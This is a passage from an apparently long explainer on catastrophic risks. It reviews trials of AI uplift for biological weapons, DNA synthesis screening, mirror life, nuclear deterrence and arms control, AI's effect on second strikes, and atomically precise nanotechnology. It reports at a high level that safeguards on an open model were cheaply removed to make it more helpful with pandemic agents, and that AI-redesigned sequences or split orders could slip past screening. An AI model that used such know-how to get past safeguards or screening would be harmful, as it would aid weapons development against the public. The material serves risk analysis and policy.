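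The trial gives little support for compounding on that scale. Three separate 1.4-fold gains would multiply to about 2.7, but the same statistical model estimated a 1.32-fold gain for completing all three core tasks.

The trial also differed from a real attack. The participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and the researchers simplified some of the tasks, so real novices would probably do worse. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those in the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine, so novices who made fuller use of AI might do better.

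Most importantly, the models date from mid-2025, and AI has improved greatly since then. The researchers also warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

### Why AI helped so little

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. If this is the main explanation, better chatbots may change little until they can watch someone work and correct their mistakes, or until robots do the work.

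The models were also often wrong. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND analysed the participants' conversations and found frequent incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The models had particular trouble with assembling DNA, often suggesting the wrong sequences and materials. A researcher on the trial said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often quickly produced plausible but wrong answers. Later models might remove this obstacle even if users' laboratory skills do not improve.

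Computer-based tests show a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, which may partly explain why the novices did better.

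The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. Hindustan Times reports that on one test of practical virology, experts averaged 22% and novices with AI averaged 28%, while the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. People were failing to get the best answers from the models, so the help they receive could improve as they gain experience, even if the models do not.

Nearly 90% of the participants also reported little difficulty in getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards. But Zhang and colleagues did not ask anyone to try the answers in a laboratory, so their result is compatible with that of the laboratory trial. AI had greatly reduced the knowledge barrier by 2025, but there is no good evidence that it had made the whole process much easier.

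### What AI developers report

AI companies set thresholds for how much help their models could give with biological weapons, and promise stronger safeguards for models that reach them. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop such weapons. Being unable to rule this out is a much weaker finding than showing that a model provides such help.

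The trials behind these decisions vary widely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A 2024 OpenAI trial with 100 participants found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, which was not statistically significant. A 2025 laboratory study by Anthropic found no evidence of a benefit, but had only eight participants. In a different kind of trial, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had an uplift ratio of 2.53, and the smaller Sonnet 4 had one of 1.70. Zhang and colleagues say that results of this kind contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Opus 4.

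*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a newer trial that provides much weaker evidence than the laboratory trial. A small number of participants had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, some using an AI model called Beam and others using Kimi K3, a model that anyone can already download. They did no laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant. Beam's developers nevertheless concluded that neither model offers material help to novices.

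That conclusion goes further than the trial allows. Both groups used AI, so the trial could not measure how well novices would have done without it. Comparing two models can show which one helps more, but both could help a great deal.

The developers chose this design to learn how much risk Beam would add to a world that already contains Kimi K3. If an equally helpful model is freely available, one more may add little. But if every developer reasons this way, each release raises the baseline for the next, and the total risk could grow through a series of releases that each seemed to add almost nothing.

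Most of these judgements come from companies that want to sell the models, but outside scrutiny is increasing. SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and called the review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security Newswire. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million committed by OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindustan Times reports that part of the lab's task is to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon.

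### How DNA screening works

A design on a computer is harmless until someone turns it into physical material. Most laboratories order custom DNA or RNA from specialised companies, which have a chance to stop a dangerous order even if an AI model helped the customer design the sequence.

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* compares the screening of synthetic DNA orders to a security check. The supplier checks the ordered sequence against databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before filling, delaying or refusing the order. A match alone does not prove bad intent, because legitimate researchers sometimes need sequences from dangerous organisms, for example to develop vaccines.

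Many companies already screen orders voluntarily. But screening costs money and delays orders, and a supplier that skips it may win the customers that others turn away. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, makes this complaint in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He wants the government to make screening compulsory so that careful companies do not lose business to careless ones.

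He also describes a technical gap. Checking orders against a list works best when a dangerous sequence resembles one already on it. AI may be able to redesign a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but keeps its harmful function. A company that sees only part of a design may also not recognise what the whole would do.

Screening for function would address the first of these problems, but it is harder to put into practice. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported in early October that an American standard was about to require suppliers to catch sequences with dangerous functions, but that the guidance on how to do this had not yet appeared.

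Screening is also far from complete. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants policies that keep bad actors from learning which companies are likely to let an order through.

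That secrecy matters because overall coverage offers little protection if attackers can find suppliers that do not screen. If 80% of suppliers screen, and 90% of those would recognise a particular dangerous order, someone who chose a supplier at random would face a 72% chance of being caught, but someone who knew which suppliers did not screen could use one of them with no chance of being caught.

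Even 72% is well below the 99% interception rate that changed the outcome in the earlier worked example. Screening does not have to stop every attack while attackers still face all the other barriers, but it is not enough on its own if those barriers disappear.

### Which rules require it

The United States introduced a new national policy on DNA screening on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in the executive order that called for it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

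Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the individual units of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also confirm customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules come fully into force in October 2027.

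Earlier American rules relied heavily on suppliers' assurances. NIST will now test the software and the suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One person's violation can also count against a whole institution.

The policy's greatest weakness is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers with both public and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but a company that sells only to private customers has little reason to do so. Most would-be attackers would presumably not have federal research funding, so the policy helps against them mainly by influencing suppliers' general practices.

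王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that three experts who welcome the policy have found other gaps. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about buyers who split their orders among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that researchers can alter existing DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch.

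Congress could extend the rules to everyone. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists in asking Congress to require screening. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, they argued that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from bad actors. Congress had still not passed a law when the White House issued its policy in November.

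A DNA synthesis screening law in one country would leave some suppliers elsewhere uncovered. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, and recommends that the United States and China discuss screening in their AI talks. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them.

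This is plausible for large exporters. *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, from the Institute for Progress, includes an older estimate that the United States makes up roughly 40% of the global synthetic biology market. But the incentive would have little effect on a small company with no American customers, and an attacker might need only one such company.

### Mirror life

Screening is meant to keep dangerous techniques from people who would misuse them. Scientists went further with mirror life and decided not to develop it.

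Many of life's molecules could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things generally use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but some researchers had been working on its basic components out of scientific curiosity.

Immune defences recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, much as a right-handed glove fits only a right hand. Some scientists believe these defences would fail to recognise mirror bacteria. Nielsen describes the fear that the bacteria would spread unchecked and cause the extinction of many species. In 2024 many of the scientists who had worked towards mirror life publicly abandoned that work and joined others in explaining the danger in the journal *Science*.

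Unlike Szilard in the easy nukes story, the scientists working on mirror life could explain their reasons openly, because creating a living mirror organism still required a great deal of difficult research. They also gave up only a future possibility, not something everyone already used.

Bostrom supports slowing down especially dangerous research while speeding up protective research. This approach suits mirror life, because the dangerous goal is fairly easy to separate from the rest of biology, but it does not suit DNA synthesis, which researchers use to make both medicines and dangerous viruses.

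The scientists' public promise has gained time, though nobody can say how much, and it binds only the people who made it. Funders can reinforce it by refusing to pay for such research. A new American policy on high-risk biology, summarised by Homeland Security Newswire, requires institutions and agencies to judge projects by their possible consequences instead of relying on a limited list of pathogens. In principle, this test can cover an organism that nobody has made yet, but the policy would not stop a privately funded or foreign laboratory.

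### A few suppliers and many machines

All these controls are easier to apply while dangerous work has to pass through a few places. Governments can supervise DNA suppliers without watching every biologist, and an AI company can refuse dangerous requests or block a user. Bostrom would strengthen this arrangement by having a few closely monitored companies provide DNA as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesiser.

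A laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser can make DNA itself instead of ordering it from a company that might refuse the order. The new American policy tries to preserve that check by requiring the machine to reject any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The check then depends on a safeguard built into a device the customer possesses.

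The policy also applies only to new machines. 王 reports that Gronvall is concerned about the many machines laboratories already own. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require it. Even a perfect rule for new machines would therefore take years to cover most of those in use.

Openly released AI models weaken the other point of control. A company that runs a model on its own computers can improve the safeguards after discovering a problem. Once it has released the model for anyone to download, it cannot withdraw the copies or see how people use them. Nielsen reports that Esvelt modified one such model for only a few hundred dollars, making it far more helpful with pandemic agents. Esvelt concluded that releasing more capable models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however strong their original safeguards were.

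That experiment shows that safeguards on an open model can be cheap to remove, but not that the model could guide a novice through the laboratory work, where nearly everyone in the randomised trial failed. For now, open models make the remaining physical barriers more important, and benchtop machines make one of them harder to maintain.

If both trends continue, screening at a few companies will protect against a shrinking share of possible attacks. Governments could respond by watching laboratories and individuals much more closely, which would be an AI guardian's role. They could also make attacks less damaging. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one of many tools, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Those measures would help against natural pandemics as well as an engineered pathogen, however its maker got the DNA.

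## Nuclear weapons: scarce material, treaties and deterrence

Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and nobody has ever had the power to stop every government from using them. This makes them the longest test so far of whether the world can manage a catastrophic technology without a guardian. Small groups and most states lack the material for a bomb, a much tighter bottleneck than DNA suppliers are in biology. Fear of retaliation is the main restraint on the states that have bombs.

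### Why the material is the bottleneck

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are fissile materials, which means that their atoms can split in a chain reaction. Mined uranium will not work in a bomb because less than 1% of it is the necessary form, uranium-235, which is very hard to separate from the almost identical remainder. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a country has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from highly radioactive fuel. Both routes require large plants and many specialists, and both are difficult to hide.

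Nielsen puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at more than $20 billion in 2023 money. Most of that was spent on producing the fissile material rather than designing the weapon. Much of the physics has since become public, but this has not enabled small groups to build a bomb. Unlike a virus, plutonium does not multiply, so someone who steals a small amount cannot grow more from it.

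A group that cannot make fissile material has to steal it or persuade a government to hand it over. Governments guard their stocks closely, and a government that gave terrorists a bomb could not control how they used it and might face retaliation. These obstacles probably kept Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda from getting a bomb. Scarce material lowers the hazard rate by keeping the number of capable small groups close to zero, so the police do not have to find every person who would like to destroy a city.

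### How inspectors use the bottleneck

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, takes advantage of this scarcity. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. These governments declare what material they have and where it is. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras to show whether anyone has moved the contents. If material is missing, the government has to explain why. Because inspectors track the material, they don't need to watch the whole population.

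The method works best at sites the inspectors know about. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside the nuclear sites it had declared. Many countries have since given inspectors wider access, but this is voluntary. The IAEA cannot force anyone to comply. It can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb three years later. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

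Even so, nuclear weapons have spread much less than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Bostrom counts only nine nuclear states and gives treaties and other efforts against proliferation part of the credit. It is hard to say how much these efforts contributed, because some countries relied on a superpower's protection instead of building a bomb, and others decided a bomb was not worth building.

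The arrangement depends on fissile material staying hard to make. Bostrom would therefore discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers. Any method that used less energy or a smaller plant would make the material easier to produce, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for this. He thinks the world would probably be safer if enrichment became harder.

An easier method would probably help states before it helped terrorists, but that would be dangerous too. Nine nuclear states form 36 possible pairs of opponents, while 20 would form 190. Most of those pairs would have no quarrel, but crises could start in more places, and more stocks would need guarding.

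### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed an institution much closer to a guardian. An American committee had concluded that inspectors could not reliably police national nuclear industries, because the same materials and plants can be used for both power and bombs. It recommended that an international body own the dangerous parts of the industry. Bernard Baruch, the US representative to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, presented a version of this plan in June.

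An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security. It would license and inspect the rest, and do its own research to keep its knowledge ahead of everyone else's. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no Security Council member could use its veto to protect them. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

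The Soviet Union objected to the inspections, which would have opened its territory while the United States still had the only bombs. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying nuclear weapons first, but the Americans would not disarm before they could check that nobody else was building a bomb. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto, which protected his country in an organisation where the Americans had far more allies.

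In December, 10 of the commission's 12 members voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet agreement, the plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. According to Bostrom, most of the Manhattan Project scientists had favoured international control of this kind, but by then they had little influence.

Any guardian with power over states would raise the same dispute. If the great powers keep a veto, the guardian cannot stop the most dangerous of them. If they give up the veto, they have to trust whoever designed the guardian, and some country has to disarm first. Baruch made his proposal when only one country had the bomb, whereas an agreement today would need the consent of nine.

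### How deterrence works

The superpowers relied on deterrence rather than on an authority above them. Deterrence means convincing an opponent that attacking would bring it more harm than gain. It depends on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. As long as both sides have this ability, a first strike is suicidal, as Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy explained in a November 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Lalwani is a former White House technology official, and Winter-Levy studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment.

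Deterrence can protect a weaker state from a stronger one. Winter-Levy says that the United States cannot push Russia too far on matters Russia considers vital, even though the American economy is about 15 times as large. In such a contest, resolve and willingness to run risks matter more than wealth or the number of weapons.

The balance took time to develop. According to Bostrom, American war plans before the mid-1960s leaned much more towards attacking Soviet nuclear forces first in a crisis. Keeping bombers always in the air made them harder to destroy, but it was expensive and increased the risk of accidents. Hardened silos protected land-based missiles, but a country with enough of those missiles could threaten to destroy the other side's. Missile submarines were better protected because they were so hard to find.

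An attacker would have to find nearly all of a country's missile submarines, since a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker destroys all ten only about 60% of the time. But one breakthrough in detection could expose the whole fleet, and then the chances would no longer be independent.

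Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying that the Americans once knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. Winter-Levy explains that Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The United States did not attack. The Soviet Union also had other nuclear weapons, and American leaders could never be certain of destroying them all.

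### A safe first strike

Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, in which an attacker can destroy the other side's weapons before they are used, removes this protection. Suppose, for example, that a country suffers 100 units of harm if it is attacked, 10 from fallout and economic damage if it strikes first, and none if there is peace. Waiting is then worse on average than striking first whenever the chance of being attacked is above 10%.

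The other leader faces the same choice. Each knows the other may attack out of fear, which gives both more reason to strike first. If both sides had secure second strikes, attacking first would also lead to a loss of 100, so it would never be better than waiting.

The incentive would be even stronger if conquest became profitable, for example because automated manufacturing made natural resources more valuable. It would be weaker if the rivals trusted each other, and Bostrom says the scenario would be far less alarming between countries that get on as well as Finland and Sweden. Only a few states have nuclear weapons, so better relations between two of them could greatly reduce the danger.

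### Close calls

Deterrence also requires leaders to have accurate information, enough time to use it, and control over their own forces. On several occasions at least one of these was missing or in doubt:

- In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to bring a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it.
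- In November 1979, American warning computers showed a huge Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no missiles.
- In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that it was a false alarm.
- In November 1983, the Soviet Union put its nuclear forces on higher readiness in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer, an episode that *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes as a nuclear scare.
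- In August 1991, during the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters held all three of the briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear launch, according to sources that Bostrom cites.

Historians and political scientists disagree about how close these events came to war. Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban crisis at between one in three and one in two. Bostrom also cites a 2013 estimate, based on a set of near misses, that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war. Waltz and Mueller think the probability of war was always very low.

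The incidents can support either view. Petrov's satellites failed, but he noticed the mistake, and his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch. People who trust the system see several remaining safeguards here, while those who credit luck point out that his superiors would have had only minutes to decide, at a time when they already feared an American attack.

### What the years without nuclear war can show

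At least two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the risk of nuclear war had been a constant 4% a year, the chance of avoiding it for these 77 years would have been less than 5%, so a rate that high is hard to believe. At 1% a year the chance would have been 46%, and at 0.1% it would have been 93%. The absence of nuclear war so far therefore favours 0.1% over 1% by only about two to one. Yet over the next century, a yearly risk of 1% gives a 63% chance of nuclear war, and a yearly risk of 0.1% gives about 10%.

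The real risk has surely varied. If Kennedy's estimate was right, the Cuban crisis alone carried as much risk as 77 years at a steady annual risk of 0.5% to 0.9%. An average over the whole period would then be a poor guide to the risk in an ordinary year, or to how the next crisis will end.

The record of avoiding nuclear war is also subject to a selection effect, because nobody would be here to examine it if a nuclear war had killed everyone. This matters less for wars that leave many people alive, as most nuclear wars probably would. Some might even fall below Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation. States have avoided nuclear war for decades without a guardian, but we cannot conclude from this that the yearly risk is low enough to live with for centuries.

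### The case for global governance

Bostrom thinks Type-2a vulnerabilities need a stronger remedy than deterrence, because a new technology could remove the incentives that deterrence depends on. Each state might then have good reason to attack, even though all would be better off if nobody did. Better policing within each country could make matters worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda.

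Bostrom wants an institution that can reliably settle disputes of this kind. If a safe first strike became possible, the institution could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, and could carry out whatever inspections were needed to stop states from rebuilding them. It might keep some nuclear weapons itself in case a state cheated. These powers go at least as far as those in Baruch's plan, though the institution would need them only where failure could devastate civilisation. Bostrom accepts that a world government could become a single point of failure, because a harmful group that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

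He also doubts that governments could build such an institution in time. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger. Eliminating most of the weapons would have greatly reduced that danger and could have saved more than $10 trillion, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. States need time to understand a proposal, negotiate the details and set up inspections, and one may change its mind while others are still deciding. A future weapon might not leave them that much time, so he recommends starting during periods of relative peace.

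Governments have made large cuts to their nuclear arsenals without any authority above them. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. The United States and Russia, which own most of those that remain, now have roughly 4,000 each, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). But the remaining weapons could still cause a catastrophe, and a country that has reduced its stock can build it up again.

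There is also a case against removing all nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider deterrence a central reason the superpowers never fought a total war. If they are right, abolition could make a large conventional war more likely, unless the new institution could prevent such a war too.

### Arms control in late 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no expiry date, but the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, New START, ended on 5 February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections under the treaty stopped in 2020 during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023, although both countries said they continued to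 respect the limits.

Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. The Los Angeles Times reports that China's arsenal has grown from 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020. China refuses to join because it still has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia. Russia wants any wider agreement to cover Britain and France.

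American and Russian negotiators agreed in February to begin arms control talks quickly. In late September, a Kremlin spokesman was still complaining that the talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

On 19 November, Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and declared that nobody could win a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Gulf News reported in *'No winners in nuclear war'* that they set no deadline and did not commit to a new treaty.

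Such declarations can still lead to arms control agreements. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made a similar statement in 1985. Two years later they agreed to eliminate a category of missiles, and the START I treaty followed in 1991. For now, though, Bostrom's worry about timing looks justified, because talks on limiting a well-understood weapon are moving slowly while AI may be changing how vulnerable those weapons are to attack.

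### Could AI make a first strike safe?

Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy all of the other side's weapons, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build defences that could stop the surviving missiles. AI might help with each, for example by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites to locate submarines. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns of a "transparent ocean" and suggests that AI might also find every mobile missile launcher. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, adds that reliable detection of submarines could weaken a state's confidence that it could retaliate.

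Winter-Levy expects submarines to remain very hard to find. Seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and submarines are getting quieter in increasingly noisy oceans. Defenders can also jam sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys. He cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Lalwani acknowledges that a very sudden advance in AI could change this, because defenders might not have time to respond.

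Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor that can stop it costs $10 million, the defence has to spend ten times as much as the offence. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defence would spend only a tenth as much. The country with better AI could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in space, along with satellites and underwater drones to track submarines. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s.

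Research and administration account for 49% to 69% of spending at two space companies Pimpale examines. Even if AI made all of that free, total costs would fall only to between a half and a third of their present level. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting the remaining costs, which include welding, assembly and materials, by about 70% to 80%. He argues that many of these costs also come from office work and that military products have more paperwork to automate. That may be true, but his forecast then depends on savings throughout the supply chain.

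States might react long before anyone could carry out such a strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect nuclear powers that fear losing their weapons to move closer to hair-trigger alert and to take ambiguous warnings more seriously. A false alarm like Petrov's would then be more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that governments with less time to decide might let AI make launch decisions. It cites the strategist Kenneth Payne's warning that an AI programmed to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban crisis that human officials avoided.

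Horowitz (2026) argues that states are less likely to use AI in such dangerous ways when they are confident they could retaliate. If so, countries with small or exposed arsenals may be the most tempted to automate, and reassuring them would reduce the danger for everyone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes mechanisms in AI hardware that could help a state prove that its AI work will not undermine other countries' deterrents. This would resemble nuclear safeguards, except that inspectors would check computers instead of uranium. But Pimpale points out that the country with the best AI would have little reason to accept limits that mainly helped its rivals.

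Anyone trying to build an AI guardian would face the same problem. To stop every nuclear state from attacking, the guardian would probably need the power to defeat their deterrents, and those states could not be sure that its builder would use that power only to keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb. A government that saw a rival close to completing a guardian might decide to attack while it still could.

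## Advanced nanotechnology: replicators, weapons and shields

Nuclear controls work because bombs need a material that is rare and hard to make. Advanced nanotechnology would build mainly with carbon and other common elements, so inspectors would have no similar material to track. But nobody has built it yet, so estimates of its dangers rest on theory.

### Four levels of nanotechnology

Atomically precise manufacturing is the form of nanotechnology that worries people most. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) describe it in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* as a proposed way to assemble large objects from very small parts, following a data file and putting every atom in its intended place. They say it is unclear whether this is feasible.

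Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, use a scale of four levels that they take from the engineer Eric Drexler and his co-author Dennis Pamlin:

- **Level 1** includes chemical synthesis, nanomaterials, the fine patterning of computer chips, and biotechnology.
- **Level 2** includes large molecules that assemble themselves with atomic precision, and instruments that move atoms or molecules mechanically.
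- **Level 3** includes molecular machines that build other structures, whether they resemble the machinery of living cells or tiny factory equipment.
- **Level 4** is atomically precise manufacturing fast enough to make products in bulk.

Peterson and colleagues attribute catastrophic risk to Level 4, which they think is decades away. They treat biological attack as a separate and more urgent danger, although biotechnology is at Level 1 on this scale.

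### What laboratories can do in 2026

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has recently published experiments at Level 2. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers reversed this arrangement by moving a flat silicon chip over molecules standing upright on a surface. Each molecule acts as a tip and can also add atoms to the chip or remove them.

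Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points, at four degrees above absolute zero. They succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts to place a single pair. They also drew an X out of 18 carbon atoms and joined pairs into chains of four. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) instead removed about ten silicon atoms in sequence.

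Bulk manufacturing is still a very long way off. Cowie and colleagues' most complex pattern contained eight carbon atoms and took four steps, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, so the chance of completing the whole pattern was about 70%. Even if every step worked 97% of the time, a sequence of 100 steps would succeed only 5% of the time.

The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas has estimated that the simplest machine able to copy itself would contain about 70 million atoms. A builder placing them one by one would need an error rate of about one in 100 million to have an even chance of making no mistakes. Error correction would relax this requirement, and Blue and colleagues have made a start on it by picking up stray silicon atoms. But one tiny fabricator could never make a large product alone. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) proposes a factory that would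 contain a great many fabricators and join small parts into larger and larger ones.

### The dispute over feasibility

Drexler made the idea famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which described "assemblers" that build things by positioning molecules. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, thought such machines were physically impossible. He argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms.

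The two men argued the point in letters that Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would position whole reactive molecules, and that enzymes show chemistry can be precise without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water, where nobody can make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler said his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in the right place and keep them away from everything else, preventing most unwanted reactions. Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but he expected the wrong one most of the time, and thought the reliable reactions would make "a very, very short list".

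The New Atlantis (2004) judged that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. That was a fair point about the debate, but building the machine he proposed is much harder than defending the idea against critics.

The Ottawa experiments now provide some evidence. On bare silicon, Blue and colleagues' tool deposited carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and it often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Cowie and colleagues got much better results with the same tool by coating the silicon with hydrogen and leaving two reactive spots where the carbon should go. When Blue and colleagues replaced a germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened the tool's legs, it removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

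Drexler had said that chemists could change the conditions when a reaction went wrong, and here they did. The results count against Smalley's view that mechanical positioning in a vacuum is too clumsy for reliable chemistry. But very few reactions are reliable still. According to a biographical note on one of the company's scientists in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the work resolved the question of feasibility. That is true at most for single reactions, and a working factory would need much more.

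### Sixty doublings

*Engines of Creation* also contains the best-known warning about nanotechnology. Drexler imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that could feed on almost anything, copy themselves and reduce the living world to dust within days. People soon named this scenario "grey goo".

The danger in this scenario comes from repeated doubling. One gram of replicators becomes about a kilogram after ten doublings and about a tonne after twenty. After sixty, it becomes about 10^18 grams, roughly the dry mass of all living things on Earth.

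Drexler estimated that a molecular manufacturing system could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. At that speed, sixty doublings would take less than 17 hours. With ten doublings left, the replicators would have consumed less than 0.1% of their final total, and they would consume the rest in under three hours.

### Freitas's limits

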